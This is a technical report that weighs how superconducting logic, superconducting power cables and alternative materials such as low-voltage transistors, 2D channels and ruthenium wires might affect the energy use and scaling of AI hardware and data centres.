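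These comparisons are rough, and rated speeds overstate what GPUs achieve. In the matrix multiplication described earlier, the power limit held the B200 to about 2.7 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly 60% of its rating. Superconducting designs would also improve before anyone built them, but so would GPUs. A twofold lead in a simulation is small for a technology still at the test-circuit stage.

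Energy use might be a better reason than speed to want such a machine. Kundu and colleagues leave the power breakdown for later work. If all 8,000 junctions in a unit switched once per multiply-add, at the 0.21 attojoules of a typical small junction, the arithmetic chip would give off 2 W of heat. With cooling by the most efficient helium plants, this would become about 720 W of electricity. An H100 uses about as much, 700 W, but the superconducting chip would do 2.5 times the arithmetic (own calculations).

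Promoters claim much larger gains. In an announcement carried by EEJournal, imec claimed a 100-fold gain in power efficiency over a 7-nanometre CMOS system, which uses older technology than the H100. The start-up Snowcap Compute claims 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including cooling. To achieve a 25-fold gain over an H100, the modelled chip would have to give off about 0.2 W instead of 2 W. That is possible if most junctions stay idle during an operation or have smaller critical currents, but the 2 W estimate also leaves out memory, control circuits and the link to the DRAM.

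### Too few junctions and too little memory

Imec's model assumes about 4 million junctions per square millimetre, while 5-nanometre CMOS has about 170 million transistors. The superconducting circuit's clock is 15 times as fast, which makes up for part of the 42-fold gap in density, but the circuit needs more devices for the same job. Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram (2026) explain in *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* that a logic gate takes more junctions than transistors because a junction has two terminals and a transistor has three. In most designs, each gate waits for a clock pulse, and signals that arrive by a shorter route need extra junctions to delay them. An output can drive only one input, so every branch in a wire needs a splitter.

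The loops that store bits are the other reason for the low density. A smaller junction has a lower critical current, so its loop needs more inductance, which usually means a longer wire. Razmkhah and colleagues cite a 32-bit multiplier that takes up 550 square millimetres, two thirds of the area of an H100 chip, in a process at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the main American centre for these circuits. The multiplier needs about 85 amperes.

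Razmkhah and colleagues propose replacing the wire inductors with stacks of junctions, which also have inductance but take up little more room than a single junction. They add a second type of junction that shifts the phase by half a turn, so half a flux quantum can store a bit and the loop needs a fifth of the inductance. They project a hundredfold increase in density over ordinary flux-quantum logic, but have not yet demonstrated it in devices.

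Lincoln Laboratory is taking a less radical approach. *Fabrication and Properties of NbN/NbNx/NbN and Nb/NbNx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2025) describes work on junctions that need no separate damping resistor, for use with compact thin-film inductors. Kinetic inductance would slow signals in thin wires, but it is useful in these inductors because it provides more inductance in a short length. Johnson (2026) gives the laboratory's target as about 100 million junctions per square centimetre, a quarter of the density in imec's model. Golden, Semenov and Tolpygo, who also work with the laboratory's process, write in *Development of a Neuromorphic Network Using BioSFQ Circuits* (2024) that the densities achieved and projected so far are "insufficient for direct competition with CMOS technology".

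The low density affects memory most. In imec's design, a bit of on-chip memory takes eight junctions and 1.86 square micrometres, 89 times the area of a CMOS memory cell. The modelled machine still has 4.19 gigabytes of shared cache, compared with 50 megabytes on an H100. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this cache could hold all the data a small language model stores about the text so far, and make the steps that use that data two to four times as fast. At their density of 4 megabytes per square centimetre, the cache would cover about 1,050 square centimetres, or 11 chips of 144 square millimetres for every processor. The same amount of CMOS memory would fit in less than 10 square centimetres (own arithmetic).

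A language model's weights would not fit in such a cache, so the machine has to fetch them from ordinary semiconductor memory. Superconducting logic sends millivolt pulses, while CMOS needs a steady signal of around 1 volt. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) reviews the circuits that connect the two. A typical interface raises the pulse to about 5 millivolts with one small junction circuit, then to about 45 millivolts with a stack of junctions, and then passes it to a transistor amplifier. The stacks work at a few gigahertz at most, and one hybrid memory of this kind has run at 1 GHz. A processor with a 30 GHz clock would need 30 such memory lines to supply one of its own wires at full speed.

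### What a room-temperature material would change

A room-temperature superconducting computer would need no refrigerator and no data bridge between 4 K and 77 K. Wires that carry data into a cold zone also carry heat, so designers have to limit how many they use. At room temperature, memory could sit beside the processor, as it does in a GPU, and 16 TB/s would be a normal bandwidth.

But GPUs would have access to the same memory. Writing an answer for one user is memory-bound, so a superconducting processor and a GPU with identical memory would be about equally fast at it. The superconducting processor could still be faster at compute-bound work such as training, and at exchanging data with neighbouring processors. Much of the tenfold advantage in imec's model would disappear, because it came from giving the superconducting machine better memory.

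Room-temperature superconductors would bring the output voltage of superconducting circuits closer to what a transistor needs. Each junction in the stack adds a voltage set by its energy gap. In Lincoln Laboratory's niobium process, that voltage is 2.8 millivolts. By the standard formula for conventional superconductors, a material with a critical temperature of 400 K would give about 93 millivolts per junction at 300 K, so around ten junctions in series could drive a transistor directly (own arithmetic). This assumes that the junctions would still hold their output voltage at 300 K, where many electron pairs are already broken.

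Density would probably fall at room temperature, because thermal noise requires larger critical currents. At imec's density, each junction has a square half a micrometre wide. The 1.9-micrometre junction estimated earlier, which keeps today's error margin, would allow at most 280,000 junctions per square millimetre, one-fourteenth of imec's density. With the smallest error margin, the density could stay near imec's figure (own arithmetic). Either way, on-chip memory would remain scarce and circuits would still need splitters and delay cells. Razmkhah and colleagues write that cooling, although costly, is "not the primary challenge" for superconducting circuits, and the comparison with CMOS supports this.

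Imec's stacks of chips would also become harder to build. With the same error margin, the arithmetic chip would give off about 145 W at room temperature instead of 2 W, or 100 W per square centimetre (own arithmetic). Ordinary cooling can remove that much heat from an exposed chip, but not easily from one buried under a dozen memory chips.

The strongest case for energy savings is for adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) logic. Johnson gives 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a 4-bit adder in AQFP and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for one in 5-nanometre CMOS, so AQFP uses 100,000 times less energy before cooling is counted and 100 times less after. If the AQFP loss grew in proportion to temperature, the ratio at 300 K would be about 1,400, or about 440 using the 2.5 femtojoules that Takagi and colleagues give for an adder in older CMOS (own arithmetic). Both ratios are large, even if a complete chip lost most of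 the advantage to power supply and wiring. An AQFP accelerator would still need far more chip area than a CMOS one for the same throughput, because AQFP cells are large.

### What existed by 2026

Imec's density of 400 million junctions per square centimetre is a target that dates from *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm2* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2023), which describes a chip with 16 superconducting layers of niobium titanium nitride. In September 2026 imec reported a circuit with three metal layers and 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, about 1/105 of the target density. Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* describes this as a fabricated circuit, while *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm* (Adhimi, 2026) calls the figure a "design density", so it is unclear how many of the junctions have worked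 together.

At that density, a 144-square-millimetre chip would fit about 680 multiply-add units (own arithmetic), compared with the 400,000 in the model. Wiring has progressed further. Imec has made superconducting lines 30 nanometres wide, about a tenth the width of the narrowest lines possible with older niobium processes, according to ETN's *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*.

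Snowcap Compute, the company closest to imec's approach, launched in June 2025 with $23 million to build superconducting chips for AI. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that it planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later. It does not appear to have announced a finished chip yet. Its founding team includes Anna and Quentin Herr, who also worked on the optimistic Northrop Grumman estimates of 2011, imec's 2023 chip design and the 2024 model. Because these projections share contributors, they support each other less than they seem to.

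Great Sky, another start-up, builds analog neural networks from superconducting circuits that communicate with light. *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company raised $14 million and claims to process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on standard GPUs.

In October 2026, Great Sky and Brookhaven National Laboratory announced that one of the company's chips had classified anomalies and predicted disruptions in recorded data from a fusion experiment, at a million samples a second. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that a paper is in preparation and that a network ten times as large should follow in early 2027. The chip is real hardware and did a useful task, but processing a sample every microsecond is an easy test of the claim about video. Great Sky has since announced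 a partnership with imec.

Working superconducting digital circuits are still small. Mustafa and Köse cite an 8-bit microprocessor that can run at 57.2 GHz on 11.2 milliwatts, not counting the power for cooling. One of the largest AI chips made so far is SUSHI, which imitates nerve cells and has about 100,000 junctions. Engineers have made shift registers with around 800,000, but these repeat one simple cell and serve mainly to test manufacturing. The network that Golden and colleagues built has nine artificial neurons. In *Digital-Analog concept for superconducting perceptron-like neural networks*, Schegolev, Ruzhickiy and colleagues (2026) made and measured a single neuron, then simulated a network of them that recognised 91.9% of handwritten digits. The same network reached 97.0% with an ideal mathematical function in place of the neuron's measured response.

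The most ambitious recent proposal is an image generator. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes the design, which is meant to cope with the shortage of memory. The generator represents each number as a stream of bits whose share of 1s gives the number's value. A switch that picks at random between two streams produces their weighted average, so the circuit needs no adders or multipliers and stores no intermediate results. It turns random noise into an image in four rounds of processing, which take 4,096 clock cycles in total, or about half a microsecond at 9 GHz.

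The version for 14-by-14-pixel pictures of clothing needs 6.2 million junctions, which would fit on 1.6 square centimetres at imec's latest density (this report's calculation). A version using conventional binary arithmetic would need 321 million junctions. To run at full speed, it would also have to exchange 28 terabits a second with outside memory, compared with 21 gigabits a second for the new design.

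So far the generator exists only as a simulation and a synthesised circuit. It produces recognisable images of digits and clothes, but not recognisable objects when trained on small photographs. The count of 6.2 million junctions is for a chip with the weights permanently wired in, which could run only one model. In a smaller version for 8-by-8-pixel digits, making the weights programmable would raise the count from 2.8 million junctions to 31 million.

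## Superconducting cables and the power supply of data centres

Electricity passes through about ten stages of wiring and conversion between a power station and a transistor, and roughly a third of it turns into heat along the way. Superconductors could eliminate only the losses in metal conductors, which would let the same power stations support about 1.3 times as much computing. Most of the gain would come from inside the server, where superconductors that need cooling are impractical.

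### From the power station to the chip

To deliver a power *P* at a voltage *V*, a wire has to carry a current of *P*/*V*. If its resistance is *R*, the share of the power it loses is

*PR*/*V*²

so doubling the voltage cuts the share to a quarter. Grids carry power at hundreds of thousands of volts and lose little of it over long distances. The last few centimetres before the chip, at less than one volt, can lose more than the whole grid.

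The US grid loses about 5% of its electricity between power stations and customers, mostly in the lines. The rest of the loss is mainly in transformers, which pass power from one coil to another through a magnetic core. Resistance heats the coils, and the constantly reversing magnetic field heats the core. A superconductor could eliminate only the heat in the coils. At the data centre, another transformer lowers the voltage to about 480 V and loses roughly 1% of the power.

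The power then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails. A typical UPS converts alternating current to direct current and back, losing about 4% of the power. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) says that batteries in the racks could replace the central UPS and save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery.

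Cables and busbars (thick metal bars) carry the power on to the racks. A well-designed building might lose 2% of that power in them, but long routes lose more. TechRadar's *Microsoft has some bright ideas for keeping future data centers cool* gives a loss of 150 to 200 kW for copper or aluminium carrying 3 MW, which is 5% to 7%.

Converters in the rack turn the supply into low-voltage direct current in steps. Semiconductor switches chop the current thousands of times a second, and coils with magnetic cores change its voltage and smooth it. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) combined manufacturers' figures for three such steps. The first, from 240 V to 400 V, is 98.5% efficient at full load. The second, down to 51 V, is 98% efficient, and the last, down to about 1 V, is 93.6%. Together they deliver about 90% of the power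 they receive.

AI work slightly increases conversion losses, because GPUs draw much less power while they exchange data than while they compute, and converters are inefficient at low load. When Joshi and colleagues let the load swing between 5 kW and 510 W every second, the efficiency was 89.45%, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average. Better wires would not prevent this extra loss, because it occurs in the converters.

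Between converters, a busbar distributes power up the rack at about 48 V. Lee and colleagues calculate that it has to carry over 2,000 amperes for a 100 kW rack and about 20,000 for a 1 MW rack. If the busbar consists of two copper bars, each two metres tall with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres, the smaller rack wastes about 100 W in them, or 0.1% of its power. The larger one would waste about 10 kW (own arithmetic), which is only 1% of its power but a lot of heat for two metal bars.

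The largest conductor losses occur after the last converter, the voltage regulator. In today's servers, the regulator sits beside the processor, and the current crosses the circuit board to reach the chip. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reviews designs that put the regulator directly under the processor, which reduces the resistance of the path by a factor of up to 19, to 5 to 7 millionths of an ohm. The 1,000 W chip from the earlier example, which draws 1,250 amperes, would waste about 9 W in the short path and up to 180 W in the long one (own arithmetic).

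The table combines the stages. The assumed losses are 10% for the path across the board, somewhat less than the worst case, and 5% for the wiring on the chip, as in the earlier example. Coils and other metal are assumed to account for a third of the losses in each rack converter. The figures for the grid, transformer, UPS and building wiring are typical round numbers, and their split between conductors and other parts is a rough estimate.

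| Stage | Power lost | Part lost in conductors |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer at the site | 1% | 0.7% |
| UPS | 4% | 0.5% |
| Cables and busbars in the building | 2% | 2% |
| Conversion to 400 V direct current | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Conversion to 51 V | 2% | 0.7% |
| Busbar in the rack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Voltage regulator | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Circuit board and chip package | 10% | 10% |
| Supply wiring on the chip | 5% | 5% |

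Each percentage is a share of the power that enters that stage. After all the stages, 68% of the generated power reaches the transistors. Without conductor losses, 89% would reach them, so the same power stations could support 1.3 times as much computing if the operator bought more chips (own arithmetic).

### How firm is the upper bound?

With the highest losses quoted above for the building's cables and the circuit board, the factor rises to about 1.45. If superconductors replaced only the grid lines, the transformer coils and the wiring up to the racks, the factor would be 1.07. For a site with a fixed grid connection, savings on the grid do not count, so the factor falls from 1.3 to 1.25.

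Placing the regulator under the chip would achieve much of the gain with ordinary copper. If the path to the chip then lost 1% instead of 10%, superconductors could add only a factor of 1.19 (own arithmetic). The saving may be smaller in practice, since *A Comprehensive Design Framework for Vertical Power Delivery in High-Performance Computing* (2026) cites a 1 kW system with a path loss of "less than 5%".

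However, a regulator that fits under a chip has to be very flat, which makes it less efficient. Zahner and colleagues list one that delivers 1,500 amperes and is about 86% efficient at full load, compared with 93.6% for the regulator in Joshi and colleagues' calculation. A superconducting path could let designers keep a large, efficient regulator beside the chip. About 10% more power would then reach the chip than with the flat regulator and a copper path (own arithmetic). This estimate compares a research design with a manufacturer's figures, so the real difference could be smaller.

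Distance would still cause problems because longer wiring has more inductance. Zahner and colleagues report that a GPU's current can change by 2,000 amperes in a microsecond and that designers usually let the voltage vary by 5% to 10%. At that rate, an inductance of 20 picohenries produces a drop of 40 millivolts, which is 5% of 0.8 V (own arithmetic). Capacitors near the chip supply the extra current until the regulator responds. Copper's resistance helps to damp the oscillation between these capacitors and the inductance, so with superconducting wiring engineers would have to add some resistance, probably in the capacitors.

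The conductor losses inside converters would also be hard to eliminate completely, because the current in their coils alternates rapidly and superconductors are lossless only for a steady current.

One supplier's figures for the building's wiring look too optimistic. Tokamak Energy, a British fusion company that also develops superconducting busbars, claims in *New study shows high temperature superconductors have power to transform data centre* (April 2026) that they could cut busbar losses by up to 90% and raise a 10 MW site's efficiency from about 90% to 99%. Both numbers could come from the busbars only if copper ones lost about 10% of the power, which would mean a 480 V supply reached the racks at about 432 V. Electrical designers normally keep the drop to a few per cent. The 99% figure also can't include all the conversion steps in the rack, which lose about 10% by themselves and would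 mostly remain.

### Cooling the building

Engineers measure a site's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A site that draws 110 MW to run 100 MW of servers has a PUE of 1.1. The average is about 1.5, while the best large operators report about 1.1.

PUE includes cooling energy and losses in the transformer, UPS and busbars, so multiplying the table's losses by PUE would count some of them twice. With the losses in the table, those three stages alone would give a PUE of 1.07. A site that achieves 1.1 probably has more efficient equipment than the equipment in the table, so superconductors would save less there.

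Every watt of heat avoided inside the building also saves the electricity needed to remove it. This makes the saving larger in watts but leaves the factor of 1.3 unchanged, because almost all the power that enters the racks and their supply wiring becomes heat, whether or not it reaches a transistor. If cooling adds 10% to that power before the wires are improved, it still adds 10% afterwards.

Even with room-temperature superconductors, data centres would need cooling because switching would still heat the transistors, so the hope in 2023 that they could run without it was mistaken. Ordinary engineering can save more at a poorly designed site. Lowering the PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 would let the same supply run 1.36 times as much computing equipment (own arithmetic).

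### More power through less space

Companies are interested in superconducting cables mainly because the cables can carry a very large current in a small space. *Emerging tech* (Judge, 2025), an analysis from the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, describes designs that carry 10,000 amperes in about the same space as a conventional 500-ampere busbar. 500 amperes seems a low baseline, since Lee and colleagues' 100 kW racks already need four times as much. Judge puts the cross-section of a 100,000-ampere superconducting busbar at 1/25 that of a copper one.

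Accelerators exchange data faster and more cheaply over short distances, so dense racks are useful. If power cables take up less of the rack and the aisles, an operator can put more chips close together. According to Zahner and colleagues, Nvidia's planned racks will draw over 1 MW, compared with about 120 kW for its GB200 racks.

Raising the voltage is a strong alternative to using superconductors. Nvidia is moving from 48 V to 800 V direct current, which cuts the current of a 1 MW rack from about 20,000 to 1,250 amperes. With the same copper, the loss would fall by a factor of nearly 280 (own arithmetic). Zahner and colleagues cite efficiency gains of up to 5% and copper savings of up to 45%. But Lee and colleagues point out that direct current at this voltage is harder to interrupt safely during a fault. Unlike alternating current, it does not pass through zero many times a second, which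 would help to put out an electric arc.

VEIR, a Massachusetts start-up whose investors include Microsoft, has run the best-documented trial of superconducting cable for data centres. In November 2025, it announced that it had sent 3 MW through one cable in a simulated data centre. The system can run at up to 800 V, so the current would have been at least 3,750 amperes (own arithmetic). VEIR claims the cable takes up less than a twentieth of the space of conventional cables and can carry power five times as far. The company expected to name its first customers within months.

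VEIR had not done so by October 2026. *Superconducting power startup VEIR raises $110M for AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was moving to its first commercial projects, with unnamed customers. Investors had put in $225 million in total, which shows their confidence but is little evidence of how well the cables work in service.

Microsoft is also studying the technology itself. Its February 2026 article *Can high temperature superconductors transform the power infrastructure of datacenters* reports that superconductors can make the cable to a server rack about ten times smaller. According to TechRadar, Microsoft still describes the work as development and evaluation. The company has not announced a data centre that depends on these cables.

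Fusion companies helped make such trials affordable. They need superconducting tape for their magnets, and Latitude Media's *Microsoft wants to borrow superconducting tape from fusion* reports that their demand has made the tape cheaper and better. Suppliers made a few kilometres of superconducting cable a year in 2015 and now make about 10,000, according to Uptime Institute's *Superconductivity for power delivery* (2025).

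Forecasts differ on how soon data centres will widely use superconducting cables. Tim Heidel, VEIR's chief executive, writes in *AI has a power delivery problem. Superconductivity offers a path forward* (Cold Facts, 2026) that designers will start to include them in selected projects within one to three years. Judge expects wide use between 2035 and 2040. Heidel has a commercial interest in early adoption, and the absence of a named customer favours Judge's slower forecast.

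### What removing the refrigeration would add

Today's superconducting cables sit in liquid nitrogen inside an insulated tube. A supplier's comparison on the press portal lifePR gives enough detail to estimate the energy needed for cooling. The supplier assumes that 2 W of heat leaks into each metre of cable, that connections to warm copper let in another 50 W per thousand amperes, and that the cooler works at 7% efficiency.

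A cooled superconducting busbar that delivers 8 MW of direct current over 100 metres at 800 V carries 10,000 amperes. About 200 W of heat leaks in along its length and about 2,000 W through the connections, counting both conductors at both ends. The cooler needs roughly 31 kW to remove this heat, or 0.4% of the power delivered. Copper busbars with a 2% loss would waste 160 kW (own arithmetic). The cooled busbar therefore already avoids about four fifths of the copper loss, so a room-temperature superconductor would save only the remaining fifth.

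The advantage would be greater over very short distances, because connections cause most of the heat leak and a one-metre cable needs as many of them as a 100-metre one. Running liquid nitrogen through a circuit board would not be worthwhile to save 100 W beside a chip that gives off 1,000 W. A room-temperature superconductor could be used on the board and in the chip's own supply wiring, where at least half of all conductor losses occur, according to the table.

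A room-temperature superconductor would also help on the grid. Uptime Institute estimates that cooling a superconducting cable usually costs about as much as the energy a conventional high-voltage cable loses, so today's superconductors save little or nothing in running costs. Long cables need a cooling station about every 5 kilometres. Without refrigeration, the operator would keep the whole energy saving and have less equipment to maintain. Repairs would be quicker because crews would not have to warm the cable up and cool it down again.

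A room-temperature superconductor would also need to be cheap. Uptime Institute puts the price of superconducting material at about $150 per metre for each thousand amperes of capacity, and most analyses suggest it has to fall below $50 before superconductors start to replace high-voltage cables commercially. A 2017 study by the University of Bath found that a superconducting link at 11,000 V would cost 75% more overall than a conventional one at 132,000 V, mainly because of the cost of the cable itself.

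### What holds up new data centres

There is good evidence that access to electricity was limiting the growth of AI in 2026. Microsoft's article states that "power is still the biggest limit we face". Microsoft has a financial interest in VEIR, but independent evidence points the same way. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, report that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, whereas the work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years. They list these times from planning to grid connection:

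| Region | Operating capacity | Planned capacity | Time to connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 850 MW | 250 MW | 10 years |
| Tokyo | 1,200 MW | 1,705 MW | 10 years |
| Virginia | 11,300 MW | 37,500 MW | 7 years |
| Atlanta | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 5 years |
| Dallas | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 2.5 years |
| Mumbai | 750 MW | 998 MW | 2 years |

Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Alberta had stopped accepting new applications for grid connections. The planned capacities probably overstate real demand, because developers have filed speculative applications to secure a place in the queue. In Dallas and Mumbai, connecting a data centre to the grid takes about as long as building it, so a company that can choose its location can avoid some of the delay.

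Superconducting cables would help most where a power line is the bottleneck. An ordinary line overheats if it carries too much current, and grid operators use this limit when they decide whether they can connect a new customer. A line without resistance would not heat up this way. MIT's *Startup aims to transform the power grid with superconducting transmission lines* describes VEIR's design for cooled overhead lines, which would carry five to ten times as much power as conventional ones at about the same voltage and in the same space. A room-temperature version could do this without cooling stations, though the substations at each end would also need more capacity.

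Superconducting cables could also make permits easier to get. Residents often object to pylons, and Uptime Institute suggests that underground superconducting cables at about 23,000 V could avoid the need for pylons and a new high-voltage substation. Two of these cables could carry the same current as 21 conventional ones. However, some permit rules forbid connections at such low voltages because of the risks with ordinary cables, so regulators would have to change those rules first.

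Transformers would remain a problem. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A lower-voltage link might remove the need for a transformer at the data centre, but equipment at the other end would still have to lower the voltage. Superconducting coils would make transformers more efficient but not necessarily quicker to build.

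Superconducting cables can reduce losses but can't generate electricity, and Uptime Institute writes that they "will not solve the power capacity issue". The agency expects data centres worldwide to use 946 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 416 in 2024, an increase of 127%. Eliminating every conductor loss would be like having about 30% more electricity for computing, a one-time gain of less than a quarter of that increase (own arithmetic).

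Changes to connection rules need no new material and could free more capacity sooner. Grid operators usually assume that a new customer will draw its full power when demand peaks. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that the US grid could take 76 GW of new demand, a tenth of its current peak, if operators allowed for customers that can curtail just 0.25% of demand. Some operators already offer faster connections to data centres that bring their own generators or accept cuts when the grid is short of power.

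## Other materials that could improve AI chips

Eliminating all conductor losses between the power station and the transistor would let the same electricity run about 1.3 times as much computing. A transistor that worked just as fast at half the voltage would do better, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, not on resistance.

The chip in the earlier examples draws 1,000 W at 0.8 V. It uses 800 W for switching and 200 W for everything else, including 50 W lost in its supply wires. Superconducting wires would save only the 50 W, so the chip would do 1.05 times as much work per joule. Halving the voltage at the same clock speed would cut switching power from 800 W to 200 W. Even if everything else still used 200 W, the chip would do 2.5 times as much work per joule (own arithmetic).

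### Transistors that switch at a lower voltage

Ordinary transistors don't run well at 0.4 V. The gate turns a transistor off by raising an energy barrier in the channel, the strip of semiconductor that carries the current, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier. To cut the current tenfold, the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts at room temperature and 71 millivolts at 85 °C. Cutting it by a factor of 100,000 therefore takes at least 300 to 355 millivolts, depending on the temperature (own arithmetic), which leaves very little of a 0.4 V supply to make the transistor conduct well when it is on.

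Tunnel transistors get around this limit. Their electrons pass through a thin barrier instead of over it, and the gate controls the range of energies at which they can tunnel. The few very energetic electrons then matter much less, so in principle changing the gate voltage by less than 60 millivolts can change the current tenfold.

Pan and Naeemi compared computer models of tunnel transistors and many other proposed devices in a 32-bit arithmetic unit, including a gallium nitride tunnel transistor simulated at 0.4 V. Several devices used less energy than fast silicon transistors but took longer per operation. With heat capped at 10 W per square centimetre, one of the slower tunnel transistors did more additions per second in a given area than the fast silicon, which could not run at full speed without exceeding the cap. An H100 gives off about 86 W per square centimetre, so the cap limits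 silicon more than real cooling systems do.

Designers can recover some of the lost speed by splitting each calculation into many small steps and starting the next calculation before the last one has finished. With this technique, most of the electronic devices in the benchmark had a higher throughput than fast silicon under the same cap. It suits matrix multiplication, which involves many independent operations, but it would not produce any single result sooner.

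Other low-voltage devices had more serious drawbacks. Negative-capacitance transistors use a ferroelectric layer to amplify the gate voltage, and the model adds 10 picoseconds for that layer to switch. The gates in Hassan and colleagues' simulated loop took about 4 picoseconds each, so this delay would more than triple the time per gate (own arithmetic). Two very-low-voltage devices carry only ten times as much current when on as when off, so leakage used most of their energy. Magnetic devices were slower than electronic ones, and most also used more energy.

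The benchmark dates from 2017 and is based on simulations of single devices, many of them idealised. No manufacturer makes processors from these transistors, and no one has yet built one that runs at full speed, so the 2.5-fold gain is an upper bound.

### Thinner channels and carbon nanotubes

Two-dimensional materials, which are a few atoms thick, are closer to production. In a channel this thin, the gate controls all of the current, so the transistor can be shorter without leaking. The channel still has the 60-millivolt limit, but the better control could let designers lower the voltage somewhat. If they reached 0.6 V at the same speed, switching power in the 1,000 W chip would fall from 800 to 450 W, and the chip would do about 1.5 times as much work per joule (own arithmetic).

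In June 2026, imec, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML presented both types of transistor that CMOS needs, made from 2D materials on one standard 300-millimetre wafer. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026), channels were as short as 28 nanometres and the transistors repeated every 50 nanometres, close enough for the most advanced chips. The p-type transistors, which have long been the weaker kind, performed nearly as well as the best laboratory versions, though the report gives no comparison with silicon.

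About 94% of the transistors worked, meaning their highest current was over 100,000 times their lowest. At the same rate, a chip with a billion transistors would have 60 million faulty ones (own arithmetic). Imec calls the process a test platform, which seems fair.

Carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, let electrons travel with very little scattering, so they could carry the same current at a lower voltage. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025) argues for them as a successor to silicon, but its comparison with measurements on 5-nanometre devices also shows that at that length, electrons tunnel through the channel and the transistor no longer turns off sharply. A nanotube processor that MIT demonstrated in 2019 had about 14,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

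### Better metals for the thinnest wires

Ruthenium is the leading candidate to replace copper in a chip's narrowest wires. Electrons travel about 6.7 nanometres between collisions in ruthenium and 39 in copper, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026), so ruthenium's resistivity rises less as wires shrink. Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop its atoms from spreading into the insulation. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) notes that ruthenium can do without this barrier, which leaves more of the wire's width for metal.

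Imec has made ruthenium lines about 8 nanometres wide, repeating every 16 nanometres. *Imec showcases scalable 16nm Ru interconnects* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2025) reports that their average resistance was 656 ohms per micrometre and that 40% of the test structures met the target. Park and Tokei (2025) give the same 40% as the yield across a 300-millimetre wafer, and report that their process cuts the cost of making one metal layer by 60% compared with an earlier version. Imec intends the lines for its A7, or 0.7 nm, chip generation. These names no longer describe the size of any part, but smaller numbers mark later generations. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) puts the 0.3 nm generation at 2038, so A7 should arrive before then.

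Samsung and its partners have lowered ruthenium's resistance further by adding about five carbon atoms per thousand ruthenium atoms and then heating the metal. Leem, Ha and colleagues explain in *Promoter-driven recrystallization affording highly textured ruthenium* that the carbon briefly opens up space at the borders between crystals, which lets the ruthenium atoms move and line up. Centrum.cz's *Samsung vykoumal, jak zrychlit AI čipy o desítky procent* reports that, compared with ordinary ruthenium, resistivity fell by 29.0% in an 8-nanometre film and the resistance of very fine lines fell by 45.4%.

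At these sizes, resistance slows even fairly short wires. A 10-micrometre line at 656 ohms per micrometre has a resistance of about 6,600 ohms, almost five times that of the transistor in the earlier example, and takes about 7.2 picoseconds to charge. If Samsung's 45.4% reduction applied to this line, the time would fall to 4.8 picoseconds, and with no wire resistance it would fall to 1.9 (own arithmetic). A real superconductor would probably not reach 1.9 picoseconds, because a wire this thin could not carry enough current. Designers also tend to put connections of this length in wider wires on higher layers.

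Lower resistance would also let designers reduce the height of wires. In the simulations described earlier, halving the metal's height increased the work done per joule by 13% to 35%. A metal with 45% less resistance allows almost the same reduction in height, so it could provide much of the on-chip energy saving expected from superconducting wires.

Imec has also tried making the lines taller. *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* (2025) reports ruthenium lines six times as tall as they are wide, repeating every 18 nanometres, with a resistance of only about 240 ohms per micrometre. But taller lines store more charge, and only 30% of the structures passed the test for leakage between neighbouring lines.

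Niobium phosphide is more unusual because its resistivity falls as the film gets thinner. In *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) measured 34 microohm-centimetres at room temperature in a film 1.5 nanometres thick, compared with about 100 for ordinary metals at a similar thickness. They attribute this to current flowing mainly along the surface, though they consider the origin of the effect partly unexplained. The film does not need to be a perfect crystal, and they deposited it at 400 °C, which finished transistors can survive.

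However, the figure of 34 microohm-centimetres excludes the 4-nanometre niobium layer under the niobium phosphide. Including that layer raises it to 51, and a thinner niobium layer made the result worse. The tall ruthenium lines have a resistivity of roughly 12 microohm-centimetres if they fill half of each 18-nanometre repeat (own arithmetic). Niobium phosphide would therefore be a poor choice for those lines and would only help in conductors a few nanometres thick. Khan and colleagues measured films and have not yet shown the same effect in narrow wires.

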